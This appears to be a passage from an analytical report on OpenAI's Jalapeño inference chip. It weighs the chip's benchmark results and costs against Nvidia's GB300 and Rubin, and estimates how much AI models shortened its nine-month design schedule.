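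*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* takes the argument further with a thought experiment in which AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed from tomorrow. It concludes that production at the most advanced chip factories still might not grow much faster over the next decade, and that chip production may be safe to rule out as a path to self-improving AI, or even as a source of more than 1% of the growth in capabilities. But the essay explicitly separates production from progress in hardware design, and chips could keep getting better even if factories are slow to multiply, so it supports only part of the second view.

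Scarce factory capacity makes good design more valuable. If TSMC can supply only a fixed number of wafers, a design that gets 30% more work out of each wafer provides 30% more computing power. Patel's argument therefore counts against the benefits of faster design much more than against those of better design.

### Software first

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops that could arise once AI can do the work of improving AI.

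In the software loop, AI models develop better training algorithms, better data and better ways of using a model after training. The lab uses these to train a new model on the chips it already has, and the new model continues the research. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months. Improving an already trained model takes much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories can then produce chips that do more calculations per second. AI developers use the new chips to train more capable models or to run more copies of existing ones, which gives them more research labor for the next chips. This loop takes longer because the factories have to adopt any new technology and then make enough chips to matter.

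The chip production loop needs robots to do all the physical work of making chips, from mining raw materials to building and running factories. More factories would make more chips for training AI, and that AI would design better robots, which would build more factories. Each round takes years with current construction methods.

The table gives the authors' rough estimates of the room for growth in effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as extra computing power.

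| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | Months, or less for changes after training | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip and equipment companies | Many months | About a millionfold, of which a hundredfold is within the current paradigm |
| Chip production | All labor in building and running chip factories | Years | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

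Designing an accelerator for an existing process node is only one part of the chip technology loop, and a relatively quick one. A better ASML machine helps only after someone builds it and installs it in a factory, but an existing production line can often start making a new chip design within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues. They also estimate that making as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has been doubling.

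These delay estimates are too short for a newcomer such as OpenAI, which still has to get its first chips working and write software for them. Nvidia has mature software and has already reserved factory capacity, so it could come closer to the paper's figures. Longer delays strengthen the paper's case for software first, because they make hardware less attractive to anyone in a hurry.

The paper also argues that software research will be easier to automate than chip research. AI labs can generate the data they need themselves and have direct access to their own workflows. Chip research involves more varied tasks, and much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies, so there is less to train a model on. Some results require physical experiments.

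Davidson and colleagues argue that anyone trying to speed up AI would therefore start with software, where the delays are shortest. As those gains ran out, they would move on to the work with the next-shortest delay, such as chip design that doesn't require refitting factories. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop only about even odds of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, and they think other researchers have paid too little attention to the hardware loops.

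OpenAI's chip program provides some support for starting with software. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of one open model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as versions written by human experts. The figures don't apply to the whole model, but the company could use the faster kernels right away on chips it already had, while a better arithmetic circuit would have to wait for the next chip.

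### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears when the claims are compared. OpenAI doesn't claim that designing its own chips will free it from supply limits, and it expects to keep deploying Nvidia's chips widely, for inference as well as training.

Patel also argues, in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that the biggest gains in AI come from optimizing the model, the kernels and the chip together, which can turn several twofold improvements into a hundredfold one. His firm, SemiAnalysis, called Jalapeño's development extremely fast. The view that AI helps engineers design better chips is compatible with the view that factories limit how many of those chips anyone gets.

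What counts as a good design also depends on which resource is scarcest. Ho and Lorica discuss why power, rather than chips, is becoming the bottleneck in data centers. If power is the limit, a chip that does 50% more work per watt lets the same data center do 50% more work. Patel expects the United States to manage its power supply and sees chip production as the bigger problem. If he is right, work per wafer matters more than work per watt, and a chip that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

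The software-first view leaves room for chip work too. OpenAI has an AI for Chips team that aims to help engineers develop better chips and shorten design cycles, according to the job listing *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design*. The team combines research, model training and hardware expertise, so some of the effort that could have gone into algorithms is already going to chips, though the listing doesn't give the amount.

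The strong form of the loop view is harder to reconcile with the other two. For hardware progress to keep accelerating, each generation of chips has to make the next one noticeably better or quicker to develop. A one-time improvement in chip design would still be valuable, but it wouldn't sustain that acceleration. Jalapeño can contribute only indirectly, since it isn't designed for training. It could free other chips for training, or run the models that help engineers with the next design.

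### The questions on which they part

The evidence so far bears on six questions:

1. Are in-house chips better than the ones labs can buy? If they only match Nvidia's, a lab may save money, but hardware progress doesn't speed up.
2. Did AI cause Jalapeño's short schedule? OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software engineers. If those account for most of the nine months, other companies can't expect the same speed just by using better models.
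3. Does AI improve on what experts can do? Brockman's examples were all ideas that people would have reached with more time. Finding them sooner is useful, but an AI that found circuits experts would miss could raise the quality of chips much further.
4. Can AI do the rest of the design work? Shrinking a circuit is a narrow task with a clear score. Ricursive's "designless" companies would need AI to handle everything from the specification to the layout, including verification, which takes up most of the effort.
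5. How much of the delay lies in design? The less of it there is, the stronger the case for the second view. The answer may differ between a lab's first chip and the fifth generation of an established line.
6. Where does research effort pay most? A lab has limited computing power and few top researchers, and whatever it spends on chips it can't spend on algorithms. Chip design could be worth automating and still come second.

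## Whether in-house chips beat the ones labs can buy

In tests that OpenAI published in August 2026, its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. But Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin, and Jalapeño is about level with Rubin on cost, according to the best available estimate. An in-house chip earns back its design cost only if it beats the chips a lab can buy by a large enough margin.

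### How Jalapeño works

A GPU's cores share one memory system. Any core can read any address, but distance and other traffic delay the data. Programmers hide the delay by giving the cores other work while they wait, which is easy with large batches but hard when the chip serves a few users at top speed.

OpenAI's engineers divided Jalapeño into 64 core slices and gave each its own portion of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers OpenAI's talk at the annual chip conference of that name. Software assigns the weights and the KV cache to memory locations in advance, so that most reads stay within a slice. Cores still have to combine their results. They use a dedicated fast network for the most common communication patterns and a more flexible general network for everything else, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

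The arithmetic units form grids, as in Google's TPUs, but they also handle small matrices well. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-column grid, and the second pass uses only 44 columns, whereas smaller grids leave fewer columns idle.

On most accelerators, software explicitly copies data into on-chip memory, which makes the timing predictable. Jalapeño instead relies on hardware to fetch data shortly before a core needs it, with the drawback that the core has to wait whenever the hardware fetches too late. TechInsights reports that OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, to find a good fetching pattern for each size of calculation.

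OpenAI also chose to run prefill and decode on the same chips. Operators of Nvidia and AMD systems often assign the two phases to separate groups of GPUs and tune each group for its phase. That requires sending the KV cache from one group to the other, and chips sit idle whenever the mix of work shifts. SemiAnalysis thinks separate groups can still be the better choice where demand is large and steady.

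The chips communicate over Ethernet, through Broadcom's switches. Each of the 128 chips in a rack can send 600 gigabytes a second to the others. A slower network, at 200 gigabytes a second, connects 16 racks, or 2,048 chips. Nvidia uses its own link technology, NVLink, and claims in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that it has a third of the latency of off-the-shelf Ethernet.

### The specifications

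Sources give Jalapeño's memory as either 216 or 232 gigabytes, which are the same amount in different units. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) lists six stacks with 216 GiB in total. A GiB is 1,024³ bytes, so 216 GiB is about 232 billion bytes, or 232 gigabytes.

The table compares the chip with a GPU from Nvidia's GB300 system, the later version of Blackwell, and with a Rubin GPU. Rubin's memory figures come from Wccftech. Rubin's arithmetic and power figures are double SemiAnalysis's numbers for one die, because each Rubin GPU contains two large compute dies. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

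| | Jalapeño | GB300 GPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 13.4 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion |
| Memory | 216 GiB, HBM4 | 288 GB, HBM3E | 288 GB, HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Operations per byte read, to keep busy | 870 | 1,875 | 1,590 |
| Bandwidth per watt | 22 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 9.6–12 GB/s |

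Jalapeño can do less arithmetic than either rival but has much more bandwidth per watt, which suits decode. Other factors also limit its speed. OpenAI calculates that a full rack's bandwidth would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but acknowledges that real speeds are well below that.

### The August results

OpenAI tested the chip on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the benchmark as a continuous series of tests across hundreds of chips. OpenAI ran three models: its GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 (670 billion weights) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion weights). Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

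An operator can run any of these systems with many users in each batch to increase throughput, or with fewer users to increase speed. OpenAI therefore reported results at several points along this tradeoff. Each cell in the table lists Jalapeño's figure first. The per-chip figures are OpenAI's per-kilowatt results multiplied by the rated power.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
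| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 vs. 44,960 | 19,641 vs. 11,781 | 18,195 vs. 11,862 |
| Peak tokens per second per chip | 59,800 vs. 54,000 | 13,700 vs. 16,500 | 12,700 vs. 16,600 |
| Time for a whole request, in seconds | 1.03 vs. 1.80 | 1.65 vs. 5.99 | 1.56 vs. 5.31 |
| Fastest output for one user, tokens per second | 1,459 vs. 535 | 700 vs. 169 | 694 vs. 182 |
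| Tokens per second per kilowatt at Nvidia's fastest speed | 22,935 vs. 427 | 12,258 vs. 118 | 6,744 vs. 120 |

The first measure, peak throughput, matters most for the cost of serving many people. It appears to count both prompt and output tokens, in which case about eight of every nine tokens would come from the prompt. Request time runs from sending the prompt to receiving the last token. The request times come from settings close to the fastest. GB300 takes 5.9 milliseconds per token on DeepSeek R1, so 1,000 tokens account for nearly all of its 5.99-second request time.

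The speed advantage would be most noticeable when an AI agent works through many steps in order. Fifty requests like these in a row would take about 80 seconds on Jalapeño and five minutes on GB300.

### Per watt, per chip and per die

OpenAI divided its results by each chip's rated power. Jalapeño is rated at half the power of GB300, so it leads per kilowatt even where it trails per chip. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* calls this cherry-picking and says GB300 is the more powerful chip in all the tests. The per-chip figures support that for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, where GB300 outperforms Jalapeño by 20% and 30%. On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño is 11% ahead, but that test compared it with the older GB200.

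The per-chip comparison isn't neutral either, because a GB300 GPU has two large compute dies and Jalapeño has one. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño does about 1.7 times as much as GB300 per die, but only about 11% more per stack of HBM, since it has six stacks to GB300's eight. SemiAnalysis reports that data center power currently limits OpenAI, so per-watt performance is a reasonable measure for OpenAI's own purposes.

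Rated power is also only an approximation of what a chip uses. OpenAI measured at most 550 watts for Jalapeño in these tests but published no matching measurement for GB300. A data center also has to power and cool the rest of the system. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* puts the total per accelerator at 1.18 kilowatts for Jalapeño and 2.55 for GB300, and reports that the gaps narrow in this comparison. On their own, these power figures would instead raise Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 from 1.7 to 1.8 times, so the comparison probably differed in some other setting too.

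One candidate is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. OpenAI's main results don't use it on either system, but companies that run Nvidia's systems commonly do. When only the GB300 used it, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 fell to about 1.5 times at peak throughput, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in request time.

Much of Jalapeño's remaining lead at peak throughput probably comes from newer technology. TSMC makes GB300's Blackwell chips on an older process than the one it uses for Jalapeño. By specification, Jalapeño does 1.8 times as many 4-bit operations per watt as GB300, which is about the same as its measured lead. Another company with the same process and a sensible design might have gained nearly as much. Newer technology doesn't explain the lead in single-user speed as well. Jalapeño is four times as fast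 as GB300 on DeepSeek R1 with only 1.9 times the bandwidth per chip, so its short data paths probably help, though OpenAI may also have spread the model over more chips.

### Where the hundredfold lead comes from

OpenAI's largest figure for Jalapeño is a 104-fold lead over GB300 in throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. It compares the two systems at 169 tokens per second per user, the fastest GB300 can go. At that speed, GB300 produces 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, which is 1% of its peak, while Jalapeño still reaches 62% of its own peak. When each system runs at its peak throughput, Jalapeño's lead is 1.7-fold.

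For GPT-OSS, SemiAnalysis says the GB200 system serves only one request at a time at the corresponding setting. Few operators would run expensive hardware like that, and the ratio would drop quickly at slightly lower speeds. Nvidia's supporters can produce a large ratio in the same way. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found Rubin 5.4 times ahead of GB300 at 300 tokens a second per user. They say the gap is that large because GB300 is at its last barely viable setting.

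The 54-fold and 56-fold leads on the other two models arise in the same way. They show that Jalapeño can offer, at a reasonable cost, speeds that Blackwell can offer only at an extreme cost, but they are very weak evidence about the cost of ordinary use.

### How far to trust the tests

OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its labs and supplied all the numbers. The analysts watched the InferenceX runs and confirmed that the models scored the same on a set of math problems as they did on Nvidia's chips. This rules out the crudest way to gain speed, which is to make the arithmetic so imprecise that the model's answers get worse. The analysts did not run the full suite. OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage grows on its own frontier models, but only OpenAI has seen those results.

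SemiAnalysis nevertheless rates the chip very highly. First-generation chips usually aren't competitive, but on several open models this one beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test. OpenAI got these results after three months of work with the first version of the chip, and throughput at some speeds more than doubled in under two weeks. A revised version already in production should do about 25% more work per watt.

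The most serious gap is the workload, because an 8,000-token prompt with one answer is fairly easy to tune for. SemiAnalysis prefers its newer test, AgentX, which replays long coding sessions with many turns and strains KV cache storage and reuse much more. OpenAI had no AgentX results for Jalapeño in August. The three models were also no longer the best open ones, and newer, larger models are harder to get running on a new chip.

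### Rubin is the closer rival

Rubin uses the same process node and memory generation as Jalapeño, and Nvidia completed Rubin's design only a month before Jalapeño's. SemiAnalysis compared Jalapeño with an early Rubin system, using figures that the cloud company CoreWeave had published for that system in July. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt, even though only Rubin was using speculative decoding. The two were almost equal in output per dollar, counting hardware, power and data center costs.

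Jalapeño's advantage in output per megawatt looks less certain for bulk work. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin at nearly twice GB300's output per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and at about four times at around 200. OpenAI puts Jalapeño at roughly 1.5 times GB300's output per megawatt at peak throughput when GB300 uses speculative decoding. The two comparisons count power and tokens differently, but they suggest that Rubin could be at least as efficient as Jalapeño when speed doesn't matter much.

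SemiAnalysis expects speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five once the chip has it. That is possible at high speeds, but Jalapeño may gain much less at peak throughput. Its lead over GB300 there fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times when GB300 used the technique, which implies that GB300 gained only about 11%, and Jalapeño may not gain much more.

Nvidia has since published stronger results for Rubin. In August it reported up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX, though SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that figure. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a more than tenfold gain over the previous generation in work per watt for agents on the industry benchmark MLPerf. Gains that large may partly reflect the comparison chip being near its limit, as with the 104-fold figure. But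 both results cover the long sessions that OpenAI's published tests left out.

Timing also favors Nvidia. SemiAnalysis expects most of Jalapeño's 2027 output to come at the end of that year, when Rubin will have been on sale for well over a year. By Patel's figures, each Nvidia generation does at least 1.5 to 2 times as much work per dollar as the one before. A chip that arrives one generation late can therefore lose a lead as large as Jalapeño's over Blackwell. OpenAI's second chip, which TrendForce says could reach tape-out within months, will have to keep up with the same rate of improvement.

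A lab can also move a GPU from serving users to training its next model, which it can't do with Jalapeño. TechInsights doesn't regard Jalapeño as a direct competitor to Nvidia, both because it lacks this flexibility and because OpenAI keeps it for its own use. TechInsights expects OpenAI to run new or heavily used models on Jalapeño and leave many existing ones on their current hardware, since business customers build on a particular model and want it to keep running.

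### When the design pays for itself

If each chip saves $10,000, it would take 50,000 chips to repay a $500 million design. Those chips would draw 35 megawatts at their rated power, or about 59 megawatts with the rest of the system and cooling. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, enough for about 85,000 chips, so Jalapeño would break even early in its rollout if the saving is realistic.

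OpenAI hasn't published a cost per chip, but we can use estimates for Nvidia's systems to work out how low it would have to be. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB300 GPU costs $2.36 an hour to own and run. One Jalapeño does about five-sixths of a GB300's peak work on DeepSeek R1, and that much work would cost $1.97 an hour on a GB300. To save $10,000 over five years of constant use, or 23 cents an hour, a Jalapeño would have to cost no more than $1.74 an hour, which seems achievable.

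The calculation is much less favorable to Jalapeño when the comparison is with Rubin. A Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour by the same estimate. The table shows how many Rubin GPUs Jalapeño would have to replace to recover $500 million over five years.

| Jalapeño's output per dollar, compared with Rubin | Saving per Rubin GPU replaced | Rubin GPUs to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | Never breaks even |
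| 5% higher | $7,400 | 67,000 |
| 20% higher | $26,000 | 19,000 |
| 50% higher | $52,000 | 9,600 |

SemiAnalysis's August estimate roughly matches the first row. Speculative decoding and the revised silicon should move Jalapeño down the table, and improvements to Rubin's software will move it back up. At the higher cost estimate of $1 billion, the volumes double.

For OpenAI, the design cost is minor. The 10 gigawatts in its agreement with Broadcom would power about 8.5 million chips like Jalapeño, so three designs at $500 million each would add less than $200 to the cost of each chip. But if a chip does less work per dollar than its rival, OpenAI loses money on every one, however many it installs.

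### Other in-house chips

Google's record shows that an in-house chip can win on cost. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Blackwell GPUs on one large open model, with both using 8-bit arithmetic. These were the first third-party results for the chip on InferenceX. But Ironwood is Google's seventh generation, so its advantage is weak evidence of how well a company's first chip would do.

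Meta and Microsoft have had a harder time with their own chips. SemiAnalysis says their programs have not gotten off the ground despite a much longer effort. That is a little harsh, since Microsoft announced the Maia 200 in January 2026. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had dropped an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale trial, then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. Meta later used a different in-house chip for recommendations.

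In June 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft's next AI chip was at least six months late, partly because of design changes and staff turnover, and that Microsoft expected it to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. Microsoft had used the chip's predecessor, the Maia 100, mostly for internal testing. That August, Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training computer. Musk said it made no sense to divide the company's resources between two very different chip designs.

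Companies rarely publish benchmarks for failed chips, so the public results come mostly from the successes. A lab deciding whether to start a program should allow for that. If it expects half its designs to fail at full cost, each success has to recover the cost of two designs, about $1 billion, which takes savings of $10,000 on each of 100,000 chips. Canceling a design before tape-out would reduce the loss, but the lab would still need to buy merchant chips instead, at whatever they cost by then.

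## How much AI shortened the development of OpenAI's first chip

OpenAI took nine months to bring Jalapeño from its first RTL to tape-out, about half the usual time for a large chip on an advanced process. AI models wrote code, improved circuits and sped up testing during those months. But OpenAI also had plenty of money, engineers who had built such chips before, and Broadcom to do the physical design. AI seems most likely to have saved one to four months, though it could have saved more.

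### Nine months, 16 months or 19

Reported development times for the chip differ because they start and stop at different points. Lorica told Ho about hearing figures of 16, 19 and nine months for the same chip. The table lists the known dates in order. Most of the early dates come from SemiAnalysis and from ServeTheHome's notes on OpenAI's Hot Chips talk. The date for the first RTL was calculated by counting back nine months from tape-out.

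| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | First hires; design work begins |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| Later in 2025 | Code freeze |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips reach the lab |
| August 2026 | Benchmark results; revised version at the factory |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned |
| 2027 | Output rises gradually, most of it at the end of the year |

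The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. OpenAI calls the starting point "initial design", although its architects had a concept months earlier. The 16 months also end at tape-out but start with the first hires. Peddie gives the same figure in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*. The 19 months probably run from the architecture concept in late 2024 to the first chips in May 2026.

SemiAnalysis also uses "9 months" for the time from tape-out to the August benchmarks, which doesn't include the design work. In the summary of its June announcement, OpenAI claimed to have gone "from design to production in nine months", but it had only engineering samples at the time, which are not production by any normal meaning of the word.

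ServeTheHome reports that Codex was running on the chip in early 2026, but the first chips didn't arrive until May. SemiAnalysis supports the May date, since it counted three months of work on real silicon by late August. OpenAI may have run Codex on an emulator first, or its slide may have used "early" loosely.

### Compared with other chips

Kundojjala and colleagues say that going from the first code to the finished design usually takes 12–24 months on leading manufacturing processes. Jalapeño took nine months, which is three months less than the low end of that range and half its midpoint. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, also reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half. SiMa.ai took 18 months to develop a smaller chip, and Synopsys advertised that as fast.

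Verification normally takes 8–15 months and physical design 4–7. If physical design took only four months after the code freeze, the freeze came in July 2025, and OpenAI had about five months to write and verify the code. It either verified the design much faster than usual or overlapped stages that other teams do in sequence, and it probably did both. OpenAI said at Hot Chips that it was still making major changes on the day of the freeze. Most teams would avoid this because each late change can invalidate tests that the design has already passed.

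OpenAI and Broadcom suggested that this might be a record, and TechTime used their claim as a headline, *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. The claim may well be right for chips like Jalapeño, whose main die is about as large as the factory's machines can print in one exposure. It can't be right for ASICs in general, since some university courses take students to the tape-out of a small chip within a semester.

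Before language models could help, Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. That chip was much simpler than Jalapeño and used an older manufacturing process. Also counting manufacturing and installation, Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months from its first RTL if OpenAI installs the first systems at the end of 2026. A strong team could evidently produce a first chip very quickly without a language model, at least when the chip was simple enough.

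### Hardware code that resembles software

OpenAI's choice of tools made it easier for AI to help. Its engineers used XLS, Google's open-source tool for high-level synthesis, which generates RTL from code that looks more like ordinary software.

In hand-written RTL, an engineer designing a unit that multiplies and adds has to decide which part of the calculation happens on each clock tick and where to store the intermediate results. In XLS, the engineer writes the calculation as a function, and the compiler divides it into stages. If a signal takes 1.2 nanoseconds to pass through all the logic and the chip runs at 2 gigahertz, where a clock tick lasts 0.5 nanoseconds, the calculation needs at least three stages. If the architects raise the speed to 3 gigahertz, it needs at least four. An engineer using hand-written RTL would then have to move the boundaries between the stages and check the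 new version, while one using XLS would change a setting and rerun the compiler. Either way, the surrounding circuits must handle a result that arrives one tick later.

This suits language models because they are trained on far more software than hardware code (RTL), since companies keep most good chip designs secret. A model can also run and test a function in seconds, like any other program, and fix its own mistakes before an engineer looks at the result.

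High-level synthesis often produces larger or slower circuits than an expert's RTL, so many teams avoid it for their most important blocks. AI models that can optimize these circuits make it more attractive. But XLS is older than ChatGPT and saves time for human engineers too, so OpenAI could have gained some of the speed from high-level synthesis without AI.

The models ranged from o3, released in April 2025, to predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, and included internal models tuned for chip design. Only models that existed by November 2025 can have shortened the nine months. In its August account, OpenAI says earlier generations helped design the chip and bring it up, and its latest models helped optimize and program it. The strong chip-design results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what AI contributed to Jalapeño's schedule, though better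 evidence of what it could contribute to the next chip.

### Shorter loops

OpenAI started writing the code before the specification was complete. According to ServeTheHome, the team refined the specification by repeatedly measuring, verifying, learning and changing the design.

In a loop like this, an engineer or an AI model changes the code for part of the chip, such as the matrix unit. Design tools estimate the new circuit's area, speed and power, and a simulation of the workload estimates how the change would affect a language model's speed. Tests check that the results are still correct. The team then keeps the change or drops it and tries another.

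The shorter each round is, the more a team can try. In five months, a team can complete about 20 rounds if each takes a week, or about 100 if each takes a day. It can use shorter rounds to reach tape-out sooner or to improve the chip without changing the date. OpenAI reports both a faster tape-out and smaller arithmetic circuits.

Some of these steps are much safer to hand to a model than others. When a model rearranges a circuit without changing what it calculates, software can often prove that the old and new versions are equivalent, so nobody has to trust the model. This check doesn't work when the specification changes. Someone has to decide what the new behavior should be and whether the tests cover it, and a mistake could force a respin.

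In October 2025, a few weeks before tape-out, OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave the most concrete estimate of the time saved. According to Business Insider's summary of his remarks, optimizations by AI shortened the schedule by weeks. The estimate covers only those optimizations, not any time AI saved in writing code or in verification. Still, it is modest given that the design was nearly finished and Brockman had good reason to promote the company's models.

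By June 2026, Brockman sounded more impressed. All About Circuits quotes him telling CNBC that the amount by which the models shortened the timeline "was very surprising to us". Both statements could be true if the other savings were large, or if the company had expected very little from the models.

### Bring-up

AI's contribution is easier to measure after tape-out, because people and models can write kernels for the same operation and anyone can time the results.

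OpenAI had no existing software for Jalapeño. It writes the chip's kernels in its own language, Gluon, which gives the programmer close control over where data is stored. SemiAnalysis reports that some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. People worked closely with the models on the early kernels, and a more powerful internal version of Codex later took over more of the work. OpenAI also built a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%, so engineers and models can test ideas without waiting for one of the few sample chips.

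The AI system starts with a slow but correct kernel, then looks for faster versions. In about 40 hours, it raised the speed of one attention kernel, which relates each token to the earlier ones, from 0.31% to 88.94% of its theoretical limit. That limit is the speed at which a kernel would use all of the chip's memory bandwidth or all of its arithmetic capacity, whichever runs out first. If memory was the limit, the kernel went from reading 48 gigabytes a second to 13.7 terabytes a second, and could run at most about 12% faster.

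This is a 287-fold improvement, mostly because the first version was so slow. A human expert would also have improved it enormously, though probably not in 40 hours. The 1.5- to 1.8-fold speedup over experts' finished kernels is more informative, but it covers only selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS. (In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights.) If those blocks took up 60% of the model's running time, the whole model would run 1.25 to 1.36 times as fast.

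Even these experts may have been easy to beat, because OpenAI had had the chip for only about three months when it published the figures, and kernel engineers often keep improving their code for much longer. With another year, the experts might have closed part of the gap, but an operator waiting to put a chip into service would rather have the fast version now.

Getting new models to run on the chip gives a better idea of how much time AI can save. Within two months, OpenAI used Codex with GPT-Astra to get three open-weight models running well on Jalapeño that weren't in its original production plan. They are apparently the three in the August benchmarks. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had never written kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention, and Codex produced fast ones without help from the kernel engineers. In eight days, the team went from splitting a large model across eight chips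 to splitting it across 32.

SemiAnalysis also compares this with Nvidia's progress on Rubin. Nvidia taped out Rubin a month before OpenAI taped out its chip, but by August it hadn't let SemiAnalysis run and publish similar benchmarks. SemiAnalysis concludes that Nvidia's software was still immature, which is possible, but Nvidia may have had other reasons not to let outsiders publish early results. OpenAI may have been faster at getting language models to run well on a new chip, but Nvidia was faster at getting its chip to customers. It was shipping Rubin systems by August, about ten months after tape-out, whereas OpenAI plans its first small deployment for about 13 months after tape-out.

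Like most first chips, Jalapeño needed a second version. The revised design was already at the factory in August, about 18 months after the first RTL. If this is the version that OpenAI puts in its data centers, the team was still working on the design long after the nine months ended. The usual figures for other chips also stop at the first tape-out, so the comparison with them is still fair. But AI-assisted verification didn't remove the need for a revision. SemiAnalysis describes the changes as optimizations and doesn't mention serious faults, which counts in OpenAI's favor. Some of the remaining work, such as collecting reliability data with data center partners, will be hard to shorten with better code. OpenAI expects to collect that data until January.

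### What else made the project fast

OpenAI didn't have to learn physical design, because Broadcom had already done similar work for other customers, including Google. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists Broadcom's implementation, networking and advanced packaging among the reasons for the short schedule, and OpenAI also credits the partnership.

The chip's layout probably helped too. Jalapeño's fast external links are on a separate small die, made on a slightly different 3-nanometer process from the main die. Broadcom specializes in such links, and if it could reuse most of an existing design for them, a large and risky part of the project was nearly finished before the nine months began.

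OpenAI's own team had fewer than 100 people, but many of them, like Ho, were experienced. A small team of experts can also make decisions quickly, which is useful when the specification keeps changing until the last day. SemiAnalysis takes the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but also says the pace is no surprise given OpenAI's spending, practical design choices and very strong team. If those other reasons were enough to expect the schedule, it's hard to see how it can be strong evidence that AI sped up the work.

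A company can develop a chip faster by spending more money, either to rent more emulators and run more tests in parallel or to pay the foundry for priority. OpenAI could also take more risk than a startup, which might not survive a failed first chip.

OpenAI kept much of the design conservative. The chip's arithmetic grids resemble those in Google's TPUs, and its 64 core slices largely repeat one design, so engineers could verify one slice thoroughly and then concentrate on the connections. The chip only has to do inference and doesn't have to run older software. Jalapeño also has one large compute die, while many competing chips for AI training have several. Tom's Hardware suggests OpenAI chose a single die to reduce latency, but it also meant the team didn't have to split the computation between dies.

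Other choices were bolder. OpenAI adopted the new HBM4 memory before Google and Amazon did. Jalapeño's cores can also execute instructions out of order, so that one instruction doesn't hold up the rest while it waits for data. This is hard to verify, because the core has to give the right result for every order in which the data could arrive. AI may have been especially useful here. Jalapeño was therefore not an easy chip to design, though its conservative parts explain some of the fast development.

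### How large AI's share could be

OpenAI's original plan would be the best baseline, and an early 2025 press report gives some idea of it. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites the report as saying that OpenAI would send its design to TSMC in 2025 and might test the chip before the year ended. It already described this as speedy and said that other designers can take years longer.

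So OpenAI expected a fast project around the time the nine months began, when the models it could use were much weaker than today's. Since manufacturing takes about six months, testing in 2025 would have required tape-out by June. OpenAI reached tape-out in November, within the planned year but too late for testing in 2025. If the report was right, AI didn't put the project months ahead of its plan. It may still have prevented a longer delay, or the plan may have assumed a lot of help from AI. The sources could also have been too optimistic or have known only an earlier design, so this is useful but weak evidence.

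There is no reliable plan to compare with, so the estimate of how much AI shortened the chip's development depends almost entirely on how long one thinks this team would have needed without AI.

| Time from first RTL to tape-out without AI | Saving from AI | Reason to choose this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 1 month | AI saved only the month that Brockman described |
| 12 months | 3 months | Bottom of the usual range, for an expert team with a strong partner |
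| 18 months | 9 months | Middle of the usual range, and SiMa.ai's time |
| 24 months | 15 months | Top of the usual range |

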